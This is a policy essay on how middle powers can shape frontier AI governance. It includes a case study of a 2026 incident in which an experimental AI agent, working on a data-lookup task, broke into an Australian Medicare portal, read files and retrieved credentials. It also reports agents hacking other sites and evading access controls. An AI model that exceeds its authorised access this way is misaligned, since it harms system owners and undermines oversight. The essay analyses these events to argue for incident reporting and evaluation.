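# How middle powers can shape the spread of advanced AI for the world's benefit

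## Middle powers and how frontier AI reaches them

Companies in the United States and China build nearly all of the most capable AI systems. Other countries buy access to those systems, download them or go without, but are affected by them in every case. In debates about AI policy, a middle power is a state or bloc other than the United States and China with enough wealth, industry, market size or diplomatic weight to affect how AI develops or spreads. Canada, Japan, India, Brazil, the United Kingdom and the European Union all fit this definition. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Diffusion is the spread of AI models, chips, skills and uses from the countries that develop them to others.

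### The speech that made the term common

Scholars of international relations have debated middle powers for decades, but Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, is responsible for much of the term's current popularity. He spoke at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 20 January 2026, while the United States was threatening Greenland, a territory of its NATO ally Denmark. Berry and Shelton (2026), in *Canada's Carney says world order 'in the midst of a rupture'*, reported that the speech drew much praise but that President Trump was unimpressed.

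Carney (2026) admitted in *Davos 2026* that countries like Canada had always known the rules-based order was partly a fiction. They went along with it because American power also supplied open sea lanes, stable finance and collective security. He said this bargain has ended because great powers now use tariffs, finance and supply chains as weapons, which makes economic integration a source of subordination. Countries can share the cost of resilience, whereas the world would be poorer if each responded, as is natural, by making itself self-sufficient. A middle power that bargains alone with a hegemon bargains from weakness and ends up competing with its peers to be the most accommodating. He proposed "variable geometry", in which countries form different coalitions for different problems.

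Carney's speech mentions AI only twice, once in a list of Canadian investments and once as a policy problem. In the second case, he said Canada was working with like-minded democracies to avoid being "forced to choose between hegemons and hyper-scalers" (hyperscalers are the companies that run the largest cloud data centres). He said nothing about dangerous models or who should test them. Carney argued for national independence through cooperation, and extending that case to managing AI's risks for everyone requires a further argument.

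Early reviews were warm, with some criticism. Internationale Politik's *The Carney Doctrine Needs a Dose of Realism* (2026) judged it by far the best account yet from a Western head of government of how middle powers could cope, but asked for more honesty. By November Carney had some results to show. Gideon Rachman listed Canada's entry into an EU defence-procurement scheme, a newly negotiated trade treaty with the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, and agreements with the United Arab Emirates and Ecuador. His column ran in English as The Straits Times' *The trouble with the middle powers project* (2026) and in Spanish as Búsqueda's *Las limitaciones del plan de las potencias medias*. In it he also wrote that dependence will be hard to escape in technology, energy and diplomacy, and he saw little chance of Europe or Japan catching up in AI.

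### Who counts as a middle power

At the UN in September 2026, the leaders of France, South Korea, Britain and Japan all called for more cooperation, but GZERO Media noted that nobody had clearly defined "middle power". There are two main ways to define the term.

The older way of identifying middle powers is by general diplomatic weight. In the literature review in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) report that scholars look at material and military capability, regional influence, conduct in multilateral institutions and whether a state describes itself as a middle power. They add that the field has never settled on a definition.

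For their own study, Schwab and colleagues instead define middle powers by their position in the AI economy. An AI middle power hosts no frontier developer, but its market, regional influence or regulatory activity gives it some leverage over how companies deploy models and what developers must demonstrate. A jurisdiction meets the first criterion if, as of 30 July 2026, no company headquartered there had trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations, the threshold for a "frontier model" in California's Senate Bill 53. The sample of 20 consists of the European Union, Australia, Brazil, Canada, Chile, France, Germany, India, Israel, Japan, Kenya, Nigeria, Peru, Singapore, South Africa, South Korea, Switzerland, Taiwan, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom.

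Which countries count as middle powers depends on the test used. France could be called a great power overall because it has nuclear weapons and a permanent seat on the UN Security Council. In the AI economy, it is a borderline case, like Canada, because France's Mistral AI and Canada's Cohere train general-purpose models that outside estimates place below the frontier. Kenya and Nigeria would not make a list of the most advanced economies, but they are drafting some of the most demanding duties on AI providers in the sample. Taiwan has formal diplomatic relations with few states, but other countries depend on the chips it makes.

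The economic test depends on where a company has its headquarters, so Britain counts as hosting no frontier developer, even though DeepMind was a British company until Google bought it in 2014. The test also uses a fixed threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> while the frontier keeps moving, so Mistral could cross it in a year or two and still be well behind the best American models. Other definitions are looser. Foundation for American Innovation's *The Race Worth Winning* describes middle powers as nations with institutional and industrial capacity but no ability to develop frontier AI. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* describes them as advanced economies that are still leaving their options open.

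Both kinds of weight seem worth tracking because they help a government in different ways. Diplomatic weight helps it convene a summit or gather votes, while a place in the AI economy may let it withhold a component or set terms for entering its market. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) similarly argues that size, military capacity and diplomatic reach still matter, but that chip manufacturing, cheap energy or regulatory leadership can lift a country above its usual rank.

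### From chip factories to everyday use

An AI service reaches a hospital in Nairobi or a bank in Toronto through a long series of steps, each controlled by different actors. A middle power can do different things at each step.

The chain starts with the machines that make chips, where Dutch and Japanese companies are strong. The Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. American companies such as Nvidia design most of the chips, but the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual statistical survey from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), finds that a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates virtually every leading AI chip. Each chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data fast enough to keep the chip from sitting idle. The leading makers of this memory are SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea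 and Micron in the United States. Packaging companies, such as ASE in Taiwan and Amkor in the United States, then assemble and test the parts.

Middle powers hold a good deal of the hardware chain. Their governments could restrict exports, attach conditions to them, or specialize, Chatham House's term for concentrating resources until the country is indispensable in one segment. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) describes chip production as a binding constraint on the growth of AI computing this year, because new factories take years to build. It concludes that the shortage gives Washington more leverage over where chips go. It is less clear whether the shortage gives Seoul, Taipei or The Hague any leverage, partly because South Korea and Japan are among the ten signatories of a November 2026 supply-chain declaration under the US-led Pax Silica initiative (Anews, *US, 9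 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains*, 2026).

Finished chips go into data centres, and the two together are called compute, the hardware that trains AI models and runs them for users. American cloud companies own most of it. Middle powers can offer land, planning permission and, above all, electricity. Chatham House thinks energy may be their greatest source of potential leverage. It points to cheap fuel in the Gulf and to the cool climates of Sweden, Finland and Canada, which cut the cost of cooling. But a country can host a data centre without controlling it. The giant Stargate site in the United Arab Emirates relies on partnerships with the US government, Nvidia and OpenAI, and most countries' cloud computing still runs on American providers despite European attempts at an alternative.

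Developers largely fix a model's capabilities and safeguards during training, the step where middle powers are weakest. A handful of companies decide what to build, and they disclose less about it than they used to. Stanford HAI notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer publish parameter counts, dataset sizes or training duration for several of their largest systems. A government can pay for a national model, pool money with others for a joint one, fund safety research, or set rules that developers must meet to sell in its market. The EU has gone furthest in setting such rules. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk once training passes 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of California's threshold, and puts extra duties on the model's provider.

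A trained model then reaches other countries in one of two main ways. Most often the developer keeps it on its own or a partner's servers, and customers' software sends it requests over the internet through an interface called an API. Stanford HAI counts 45 of 95 notable models in 2025 as released this way. The developer can change the model, raise the price or close the account, and its home government can order it to do any of these. Winter-Levy (2026) and two co-authors at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, give an example in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*. In June 2026 Washington told Anthropic to cut off all foreign access to its most advanced model, less than two weeks after the company had given access to institutions in fifteen partner countries. The government later lifted the order.

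The other way is through an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the trained parameters (the "weights", which determine how the model behaves) so that anyone with suitable hardware can run and modify it. Nobody can switch off a copy that a ministry runs on its own machines. A government that prefers not to depend on an account with an American or Chinese provider can therefore host open weights itself, which Chatham House considers significantly better than relying on a foreign proprietary model. The government still depends on the foreign developer to decide whether to make a next version and whether to publish it.

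The last step is use in firms, schools, clinics and ministries. Control here is mostly local, so middle powers have the most freedom to act. They can train workers, buy AI for the public sector, set rules for hospitals and banks, or forbid particular uses. Most existing rules apply at this step. Schwab and colleagues found that, outside the EU, none of the jurisdictions they studied legally requires model developers to evaluate their models. Access to AI also doesn't automatically lead to use. Indonesia has more than 280 million people and a large digital economy, but gaps in skills and literacy still hold back its adoption of AI.

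### How concentrated AI development is

Much of the public data on concentration comes from *Geopolitics of AI* and *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, both by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks chips and models. Stanford HAI uses Epoch's model counts and adds investment data. The figure for Chinese investment in CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S. on investment* comes from Stanford.

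| Measure | United States | China | Others | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location of AI compute | 72% | about 10% | about 18%, by subtraction | since 2022, published 27 October 2026 | Epoch AI |
| Ownership of AI compute | 71% (five largest cloud companies alone) | just over 5% | not separately given | end of 2025 | Epoch AI, Epoch AI |
| Notable AI models | 50 | 30 | South Korea 5; Canada, France, Hong Kong and the UK 1 each | 2025 | Stanford HAI |
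| Private AI investment | $285.9 billion | $12.4 billion | not separately given | 2025 | Stanford HAI, CIW |

China's share of AI compute is about twice as large by location as by ownership, partly because foreign companies can own chips in China and partly because the ownership estimate excludes smuggled chips. Epoch's median estimate is that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip, by the end of 2025, or roughly a third of China's compute. "Notable" is a looser label than "frontier". Epoch's staff pick notable models by hand for technical advances, historical significance or citations, so South Korea's five don't make it a frontier developer. The gap in private investment exaggerates China's weakness because it leaves out money from Chinese state funds.

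The number of data centres in a country is a poor guide to whether it can train a frontier model, because it doesn't reflect their size or what is in them. Europe looks much stronger by this measure, with 529 data centres in Germany and 523 in Britain in 2025, against 449 in China.

The trend does not clearly favour the middle powers either. US private investment grew about 2.6-fold in a year, from $109.1 billion in 2024. The EU plans to put €20 billion into large AI computing facilities, while the backers of Stargate in the United States have talked of up to $500 billion. But companies and governments have announced very large data centres in several countries outside the US, China and Europe. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* works with shares of around 5% for Europe and 11% for the rest of the world outside the US and China by 2031, though it notes that projects of this size may be more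 likely to fall through.

### What governments have bought so far, and what people think they should do

Winter-Levy and his co-authors found that middle powers have made four kinds of investment in AI: leverage in the supply chain, sovereign models (ones a state controls well enough to keep using if a foreign supplier withdraws), faster adoption, and talent. Many governments have yet to make a serious investment of any kind. Others divide their money among several. India's $1.25 billion strategy backs homegrown models and wider access outside the big cities, and Singapore concentrates on talent and on applications in finance and urban planning while buying cloud services from Amazon. In November 2025, France and Germany announced a joint initiative to look for research breakthroughs, betting that new methods will overtake today's.

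According to the Carnegie analysis, which strategy works best depends on how fast the frontier moves and on the "frontier premium", the gap between the best systems and open or cheap alternatives. If the premium is small, a country can do quite well with open-weight models and focus on adoption. If it is large and progress is fast, whoever controls the best models can ration them, and a country with nothing to trade is in trouble.

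People who accept most of these facts still disagree about how middle powers should use whatever influence they have, and five views dominate. One is that they should press for joint international oversight of frontier models, with independent testing and checks on whether companies and states keep their commitments. Some campaigners want a coalition to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks. Anton Leicht, a Carnegie fellow whose position Schwab and colleagues summarise, thinks that outsiders cannot bind American developers and should pursue their own interests and govern how AI is deployed at home. Advocates of securing access want governments to bargain for the best models or build their own together. Leicht also favours this second option and, in an episode that Reed wrote up, estimates its cost at about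 $500 billion over four years. *Capability club*, a commentary from the European Council on Foreign Relations, extends the case for pooling resources to sharing AI with poorer countries, which would otherwise often have to choose between American and Chinese suppliers.

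## Managing global risks compared with gaining national influence

The five views disagree mostly about what a country should use its influence for. A government can succeed by its own standards, with cheaper models for its ministries and more data centres on its soil, without reducing the risks to everyone else. It can also accept losses at home for safeguards that mostly protect foreigners. Judging the five views therefore requires asking whether a policy leaves the country better off and whether it leaves the world better off when everyone counts equally.

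### Why the risks cross borders

Misuse of AI crosses borders easily. A criminal in one country can rent or download a model made in a second and attack a hospital in a third. The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber-intelligence agency, warned in October 2026 that foreign governments were also using AI to hack computer networks, according to The Straits Times' *Australia warns of ‘unprecedented’ AI threat* (2026). Developers' safeguards stop only some misuse. EIN Presswire's *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* (2025), a press release about a survey of 64 experts, reports that OpenAI said its GPT-5 model might help novices create known biological or chemical threats, and that Britain's AI Security Institute found several ways around the model's refusals. The experts judged that such misuse could kill 200 to 1,000 Australians a year or cost $2–20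 billion, and 42% of them expected worse. The survey's organisers were arguing for regulation, so the figures are probably better read as a measure of concern than as a forecast.

Loss of control means that an AI system takes harmful actions nobody asked for and its developer cannot reliably stop it. The incidents that companies disclosed in 2026 were milder but still crossed borders. An AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself, for instance by browsing websites and running code) can reach any server on the internet from wherever it runs. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about security incidents in which its agents did things their users did not intend, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

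A government that expects a rival to gain a decisive military lead from AI has a reason to rush its own systems into service, or to strike first. Any resulting conflict would draw in other countries. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, which studies how the world might handle very advanced AI, expects superintelligence to increase American military power enormously. His plan for how US allies should bargain includes threatening to destroy American data centres.

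Power could also concentrate without a war. Davidson imagines a United States that produces 99% of world GDP, which would leave everyone else's wealth and sovereignty dependent on American goodwill. That forecast is extreme, but smaller versions of the problem already exist. In June, Washington ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users. The Perth USAsia Centre's *AI in Australia's interests* reports that in mid-2026 OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to organisations that the US government had vetted.

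The evidence for these dangers is uneven. Hackers already use AI, and agents already break into foreign computers, but war over AI and domination by one country are predictions about much stronger systems.

A developer's home government could in principle deal with all of this, since it has the legal power to order tests or stop a release. But foreigners don't vote in its elections. Economists call the harm abroad an externality because it falls on people outside the decision. Suppose a safeguard costs the home country $10 billion in delays and lost sales and prevents $50 billion of expected harm worldwide, a tenth of it at home. The world gains $40 billion on balance, but a home government that counts only harm to its own citizens would not require the safeguard, because the country would lose $10 billion to avoid $5 billion of harm. In general, such a government requires a safeguard only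 when the cost is below s × H, where H is the worldwide harm prevented and s is the share that would fall at home, even though the world benefits whenever the cost is below H.

The gap matters less for the very worst outcomes. If a model could kill most people everywhere, the harm to its home country alone would justify very expensive precautions, and even a selfish government would take them if it believed in the danger. Such a government is more likely to take too few precautions when the harm is serious but survivable, when its officials doubt the danger, or when it fears that caution would let a rival take the lead. In September, Fortune (2026) reported that no US legislation required OpenAI to disclose its agents' attacks on outsiders. American victims lacked this protection too, so its absence doesn't prove indifference to foreigners.

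### The OpenAI agent in Australia's Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a website hosted by Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Researchers use the site to look up aggregate statistics. The harm was small, but a minister later tabled almost 100 pages of emails and texts in parliament, so readers can follow what a fairly capable middle power knew and could do at each step.

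Australia had few tools ready. Its December 2025 National AI Plan had dropped a proposal for mandatory guardrails on high-risk AI and relied on existing law instead. The plan also created an AI Safety Institute with A$30 million and no statutory powers, according to IDM's *AI Safety Takes Backseat in National Plan*. Some lawyers welcomed this approach because it avoided complicated new rules for a technology that keeps changing.

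In June OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model for internal use, without all the safeguards of its public products. One task was to find government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities, according to a company statement reported in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that the model first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Between about 4 and 5am on 19 June in Canberra (18 June in California), it moved on to the Medicare site, where it got the server to carry out instructions sent through the public reporting interface, without an account or password. It read program files and settings, listed other files and wrote a small test file. Australia knew nothing about it. Jason Kwon,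 OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later called the breach "not super-sophisticated", so the agency running the site could in theory have found and closed the hole earlier.

In July the public learned that OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, an American technology firm. Toby Walsh, an AI professor at the University of New South Wales, complained in SBS News' *'Literally terrifying'* that everyone was relying on OpenAI's "goodwill" to find out what was happening. OpenAI had not yet found the Medicare breach, which it discovered while reviewing billions of agent runs. Its security team had documented the breach by 12 August, but Australia still had no way of knowing about it. OpenAI and Anthropic later conceded in parliament that they could choose whether to report such cases, according to ČT24's *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI*. Richard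 Marles, the deputy prime minister, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the company reported the breach, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, though HeadTopics is a news aggregator and may be wrong.

OpenAI's security team finally emailed Services Australia at 2.42am on 10 September, using an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff saw the message the next afternoon. They confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September, rated the incident "low" in impact, told ASD and took the portal offline at 6pm. So Australia was able to protect its own server within a week of learning about the problem. But the prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute didn't hear until 19 September, and most of what anyone in Canberra knew about the agent's behaviour came from OpenAI.

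The security hole stayed open for 88 days after the breach. Up to 54 days passed before OpenAI documented the incident, at least 29 more before it emailed Services Australia, and about five while the agency read the email and ran checks. OpenAI was therefore responsible for most of the delay, but a law on prompt reporting would have shortened only the time between documenting the incident and sending the email.

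Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, made the matter public on 24 September at a press conference in New York (Prime Minister of Australia, *Press conference*, 2026). He had already complained to Altman about the delay and the choice of a public mailbox. His remaining options were mostly procedural. He set up a taskforce, referred the matter to a parliamentary committee and asked for advice on whether anyone had committed an offence.

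Marles said that day that the agent's activity on three other government sites appeared to be "entirely normal", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Four days later, OpenAI's public apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), gave a fuller account. According to IT-Online's summary, agents had used an exposed access key to query a Victorian health agency's system, and had tried without success to get past access controls at the Institute of Health and Welfare. OpenAI also said that the agent had retrieved credentials from the Medicare service. In its email of 10 September, OpenAI had reported no evidence of this, and officials had passed that assurance on to their minister.

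A parliamentary committee questioned OpenAI in Sydney on 6 October. Altman declined to appear and sent Kwon, who opened with an apology, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). Kwon agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the company's email. He backed mandatory reporting and promised to notify victims at once, even with partial information. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* adds that OpenAI had just reported a newer breach to the New South Wales government within 48 hours. Anthropic's head of safeguards said his company had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar Australian cases, but the committee had no obvious way to check this.

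On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations from its review and announced a safety regulator that can impose significant penalties, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The reviewers also suggested making it a crime for companies to fail to take reasonable steps to prevent their models from doing harm. The recommendation on incident reporting, as Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes it, is only to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", although CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* reported that Australia would make immediate reporting mandatory. The bill should reach parliament in early 2027, but Albanese did not say when the duties would begin, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Nach OpenAI-Vorfall*.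 OpenAI is unlikely to face a penalty. HeadTopics reports that the federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

### What managing the risk requires

Australia needed five things in this case, and had only parts of two of them.

Australia needed early information. The closest precedent is Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, which gives providers of the riskiest general-purpose models 15 days to report a serious incident and two days to report the most severe, as Fortune explains. If this breach had counted as serious, which is unclear, a 15-day limit counted from 12 August would have required a report by 27 August, two weeks before OpenAI's email. That report would have gone to the EU's AI Office in Brussels, so Australia would have benefited only if officials there passed it on. Developers can report only what they notice, however. OpenAI says its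 current monitoring would have caught the agent and alerted staff, which, if true, would have removed most of the 54 days.

Under common standards, OpenAI would have known what to report, to whom and how fast. Kwon told the committee that OpenAI had been trying to devise a standard for its own voluntary actions. Staff treated the breach as a technical matter, so they wrote to technical contacts. OpenAI had given itself six business days to publicly disclose incidents that were ready and 12 for those needing a minor investigation. Services Australia also made its own judgement, advising the minister that the breach had no regulatory implications. With more than 100 affected organisations around the world, separate national rules on all these points would lead to a lot of duplicated work and some missed warnings.

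Independent evaluation, in which people who do not work for a model's developer test its capabilities and safeguards, might have revealed that the agent tended to look for ways around access controls. But most proposals are for testing before release, and OpenAI never intended to release this model. Evaluators would have had to see the model during training, along with the environment in which it had live internet access.

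Verification means checking that companies or states keep their commitments without trusting what they say. OpenAI's account of the credentials changed within three weeks, after the Australian government had already repeated the first version. Services Australia did a little verification when it compared its server logs with OpenAI's notification, but that method works only for computers the government runs. Australia cannot use it to confirm that OpenAI has blocked live internet access in its research environments, as the company says, or that training of its most capable models with tools really stopped.

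Finally, a government needs a way to respond. Australia could switch off a website and embarrass an executive, but it could not have halted the training run and had no fine ready. Even the planned regulator will have to enforce its penalties against companies based in California. Part of the response is domestic. The portal was an old system, and the minister has asked for its data to move to a better-protected site. According to HeadTopics, Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said that the time between someone detecting a software flaw and someone exploiting it had fallen from about two and a half years to about 10 hours. At that speed, a five-day inbox delay is serious whoever the attacker is.

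The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the statement that Norway and Finland launched on 21 September, covers most of the same issues. Its 22 signatories, from 20 countries and the European Commission, ask for shared reporting of serious incidents, coordinated standards, independent evaluation and an international institution that can enable verification. Albanese signed it only two days after his office learned of the Medicare breach. The institution would convene states when models cross capability thresholds, but the signatories do not specify how those states would then respond.

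### Telling global benefit from national influence

A policy can help with these five things, help only the country that adopts it, or do neither. The table gives a real policy for each combination. Two of the placements depend on how companies or governments behave.

| | Better for the world | Worse for the world |
|---|---|---|
| **Better for the country** | Shared incident reporting, as in the Call for Control | A private access deal, such as OpenAI for Australia, if the government goes easy on the developer in return |
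| **Worse for the country** | Australia's planned safety duties, if developers respond by keeping their best models out of the country | Leaving incident reporting to developers, as Australia has done so far |

Shared incident reporting serves both national and global interests, because each country gets warnings it would otherwise miss and its own reports help others find the same weakness. The main risk is that a report can tip off attackers, which is a good reason to share details in confidence until the victim has fixed the problem. Governments can also use that risk as an excuse to keep quiet for longer than they need to. During the Medicare affair, Services Australia's security chief planned to seek OpenAI's agreement not to publicise the breach without mutual consent. Keeping quiet for a few days would do little harm, but doing so for a few months could leave other agencies with similar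 software unwarned.

Access deals are harder to classify. In December 2025, OpenAI launched OpenAI for Australia, its first country programme in the Asia-Pacific, to support local computing infrastructure and train workers (OpenAI, 2025). The programme could be good for Australia and roughly neutral for everyone else. It would become bad for the world if the Australian government protected the investment by weakening its rules or hiding breaches. The government has an incentive to do so because it wants American AI companies to invest, but so far it seems to have resisted. It publicly rebuked OpenAI and has refused to exempt OpenAI or Anthropic from copyright law.

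The planned Australian duties could have the opposite effect. Companies would have to keep safety controls in place throughout development, manage serious risks, report incidents promptly, allow independent assessments, publish their safety frameworks and respond to changes in the rules, according to UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*. If developers responded by making one safer model for all their customers, people everywhere would benefit. If they released it late in Australia, or not at all, people elsewhere would benefit from Australia's rules while Australians waited for the model or went without it. Reporting alone seems unlikely to drive companies away, since OpenAI and Anthropic both said they would welcome it, but criminal liability might.

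A subsidised national model could fall into any of the four cells. India's support for homegrown models, for example, might give its ministries a model they can keep using if a foreign supplier withdraws, at little risk to anyone else. The same money could instead buy a model that few people use. A programme that reached the frontier would strengthen the country but might add another competitor to a dangerous race, unless that competitor was careful enough to raise standards for everyone.

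National influence is a means, not a separate goal. A government could use a stronger bargaining position to secure independent testing or cheaper chips, but cheaper chips may not help anyone abroad. Middle powers are also subject to the same bias toward their own people as the United States. Because Australia has fewer people than the US, a purely self-interested Australian government would ignore a larger share of the world's harm.

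### Davidson's reasons for and against stronger middle powers

Davidson asks whether giving middle powers in general more power would benefit the world. He means liberal democracies with some influence over AI, such as Britain, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. He warns that he lives in Britain and is biased, and he calls his list a brainstorm.

He gives six reasons in favour:

- If the United States dominated the world and its political system then failed, the failure would be global. Other strong countries avoid a single point of failure.
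- Many middle-power democracies look more robust than the American one, so stronger middle powers may mean more democracy.
- They would have an interest in keeping America a free-market democracy, because they want several AI companies competing to sell to them and a dependable ally.
- More independent countries means more experiments in how to govern a society with very advanced AI.
- They could press the United States and China to pause or slow reckless development.
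- When many parties bargain, they tend to appeal to norms that others can accept, so agreements reflect their better values.

He weighs four drawbacks against this. A world with more powers may be more prone to war. Competition may push countries to race towards dangerous technology or hand power to misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with those of the people it is supposed to serve. It becomes harder to prevent harm from "offence-dominant" technologies, such as bioweapons, where attack is much easier than defence. And alerting middle powers to superintelligence could make it arrive sooner.

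Some of these arguments are weaker than they look. The argument about democracy depends on which countries gain power. Bahrain, Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates also signed the Call for Control, and strengthening them would not add to the number of democracies. The worry about alerting governments is weaker now that 22 leaders have signed a public statement about frontier AI.

Avoiding a single point of failure is probably the best argument on the positive side, because middle powers don't have to be wiser than the United States, only to avoid failing at the same time. Suppose five democracies each have a 10% chance of collapsing into tyranny. If the chances are independent, the probability that all five collapse is 0.1<sup>5</sup>, or one in 100,000. But independence is a strong assumption. If all five run their armies and ministries on the same American models, a hidden flaw or an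 order from Washington could affect them all at once. Davidson does not recommend that middle powers build their own frontier models, since he thinks catching up would be very hard. The protection he wants therefore depends on middle powers keeping access to frontier models during a crisis or being able to manage without it.

The offence-dominance argument is the strongest objection, and it doesn't require bad intentions either. One failure is enough to hurt everyone. If five states can each build or release something catastrophic, and each has a 10% chance of letting it out, the probability of at least one release is 1 − 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or about 41%, compared with 10% for a single state. These numbers are also invented, but it is hard to dispute that more builders mean more risk, as long as they don't make the existing ones more careful. Having few builders doesn't guarantee care, though.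 The agent in the Medicare portal came from one of the world's leading developers, which took nearly two months to notice.

Both arguments can be right because they concern different kinds of power. When more countries can govern themselves, inspect models and defend their networks, it is more likely that at least one gets through a crisis. But a crisis becomes more likely when more countries can build or release dangerous systems. Inspection and incident reporting fairly clearly belong to the first, safer kind. Davidson's call for middle-power militaries to have access to frontier AI comparable to the American military's is much harder to classify, because the access that protects a country's sovereignty also gives one more government the means of attack.

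## The case for joint international oversight

The governments behind the Call for Control want inspection and shared warnings, the kinds of influence least likely to add to the danger. Their argument starts from how states treat other dangerous industries. Days before the launch, Norwegian prime minister Jonas Gahr Støre said governments would have stepped in if three heads of arms companies had announced they were losing control of their products (Digi.no, *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet*, 2026). His co-sponsor, Finnish president Alexander Stubb, told Politico he was worried about biological weapons made with AI's help, cyberattacks by agents, and lethal attacks by autonomous systems, according to a summary by the Greek site Infocom. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said safeguards need international cooperation because the risks cross borders (The Straits Times,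 *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*).

The sponsors do not ask for a pause or even a slowdown, a choice that Infocom reports was deliberate. Stubb says that neither he nor Støre is a doomsayer, and he expects large benefits for medicine and productivity if people use AI well. The choice was probably also tactical, because Stubb wants the United States and China to join eventually, and a demand to stop would give both an easy excuse to refuse. It is slightly odd that the governments asked for less than the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, who had all called for slower development earlier that month.

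### The three demands

The text published by the President of the Republic of Finland first calls on companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation by people with "sufficient access". At present, developers mostly decide which outsiders may test a model and how closely. An evaluator who can only type questions into the finished product cannot see how the model behaves with its refusals removed, or read its training records.

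A company cannot make a test mandatory for itself, so this demand depends on legislators in the developer's home country or in the places where it sells. The signatories also do not say what should happen if a model fails. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a stricter arrangement, release-gate regulation, in which a regulator can hold back a model until its developer runs more tests, adds safeguards or trains it further. Neither version covers models that a developer runs only internally, such as the one behind the Medicare breach. Belfield also proposes that companies notify the government and submit a risk assessment before a large training run, which comes closer to covering these models.

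The second demand is that governments coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. Sharing reports would let a warning given to one government reach the others, but only if national laws require companies to report incidents. Britain is considering such a law, according to Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026). Access to expertise would matter most to countries like Kenya, which could borrow evaluators or use results from another country's AI security institute instead of relying on a developer's own claims.

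Finally, the leaders ask UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. The immediate result would be a negotiation. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the statement is not binding, creates no agency and sets no thresholds. Capability thresholds also have a drawback, because states that wait for a dangerous capability to appear would meet after the model exists. Belfield notes that people often learn what a model can do only after its developer has trained or even released it, which is why existing laws use the amount of computation as a stand-in for capability.

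The signatories add the condition that stronger oversight must not widen the gap between countries in access to AI's benefits. It could easily do so, because developers may skip small markets if every release needs expensive tests, and governments that treat the best models as dangerous goods may keep them from poorer countries altogether. The condition probably made it easier for Kenya and South Africa to sign. But it comes without money, chips or any promise of access, so for now it is a principle that poorer signatories can cite in later negotiations.

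### Who signed and who did not

The 22 signatories listed on the Finnish president's website represent 20 countries and the European Commission, because President Stubb and his prime minister both signed for Finland. This probably explains why press counts differ. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives 21 countries, and Infocom gives 22.

Eleven of the countries are European: Norway, Finland, Denmark, Iceland, Estonia, Latvia, Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Moldova. The others are Australia, Canada, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa, Türkiye, Kazakhstan, Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates.

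France is not on that list. ChannelNews' *Plus de 20 pays signent une déclaration appelant à une régulation mondiale* (2026) reported on 24 September that France had not yet signed, perhaps because it preferred to lead a text of its own. In November President Macron produced one, the Paris Call. It cites the Call for Control as part of its groundwork, which is a friendly gesture but does not make France a signatory.

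The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) also lists the United States, China, Britain, Japan and India as absent, and Infocom adds Italy and Poland. These absences matter more than the number of signatures suggests. The Netherlands, home of ASML, signed, but Taiwan, South Korea and Japan did not, so the group lacks most of the middle powers that are strong in chipmaking. It also lacks Britain, whose AI Security Institute is one of the few public bodies with experience testing frontier models. It is also unclear whether the countries that did sign would stay together under pressure.

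### The atomic agency as a model

Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), according to A News. Stubb told Politico that he personally favoured a new body of that kind within the UN, but he left the form open to avoid losing the support of governments wary of the UN.

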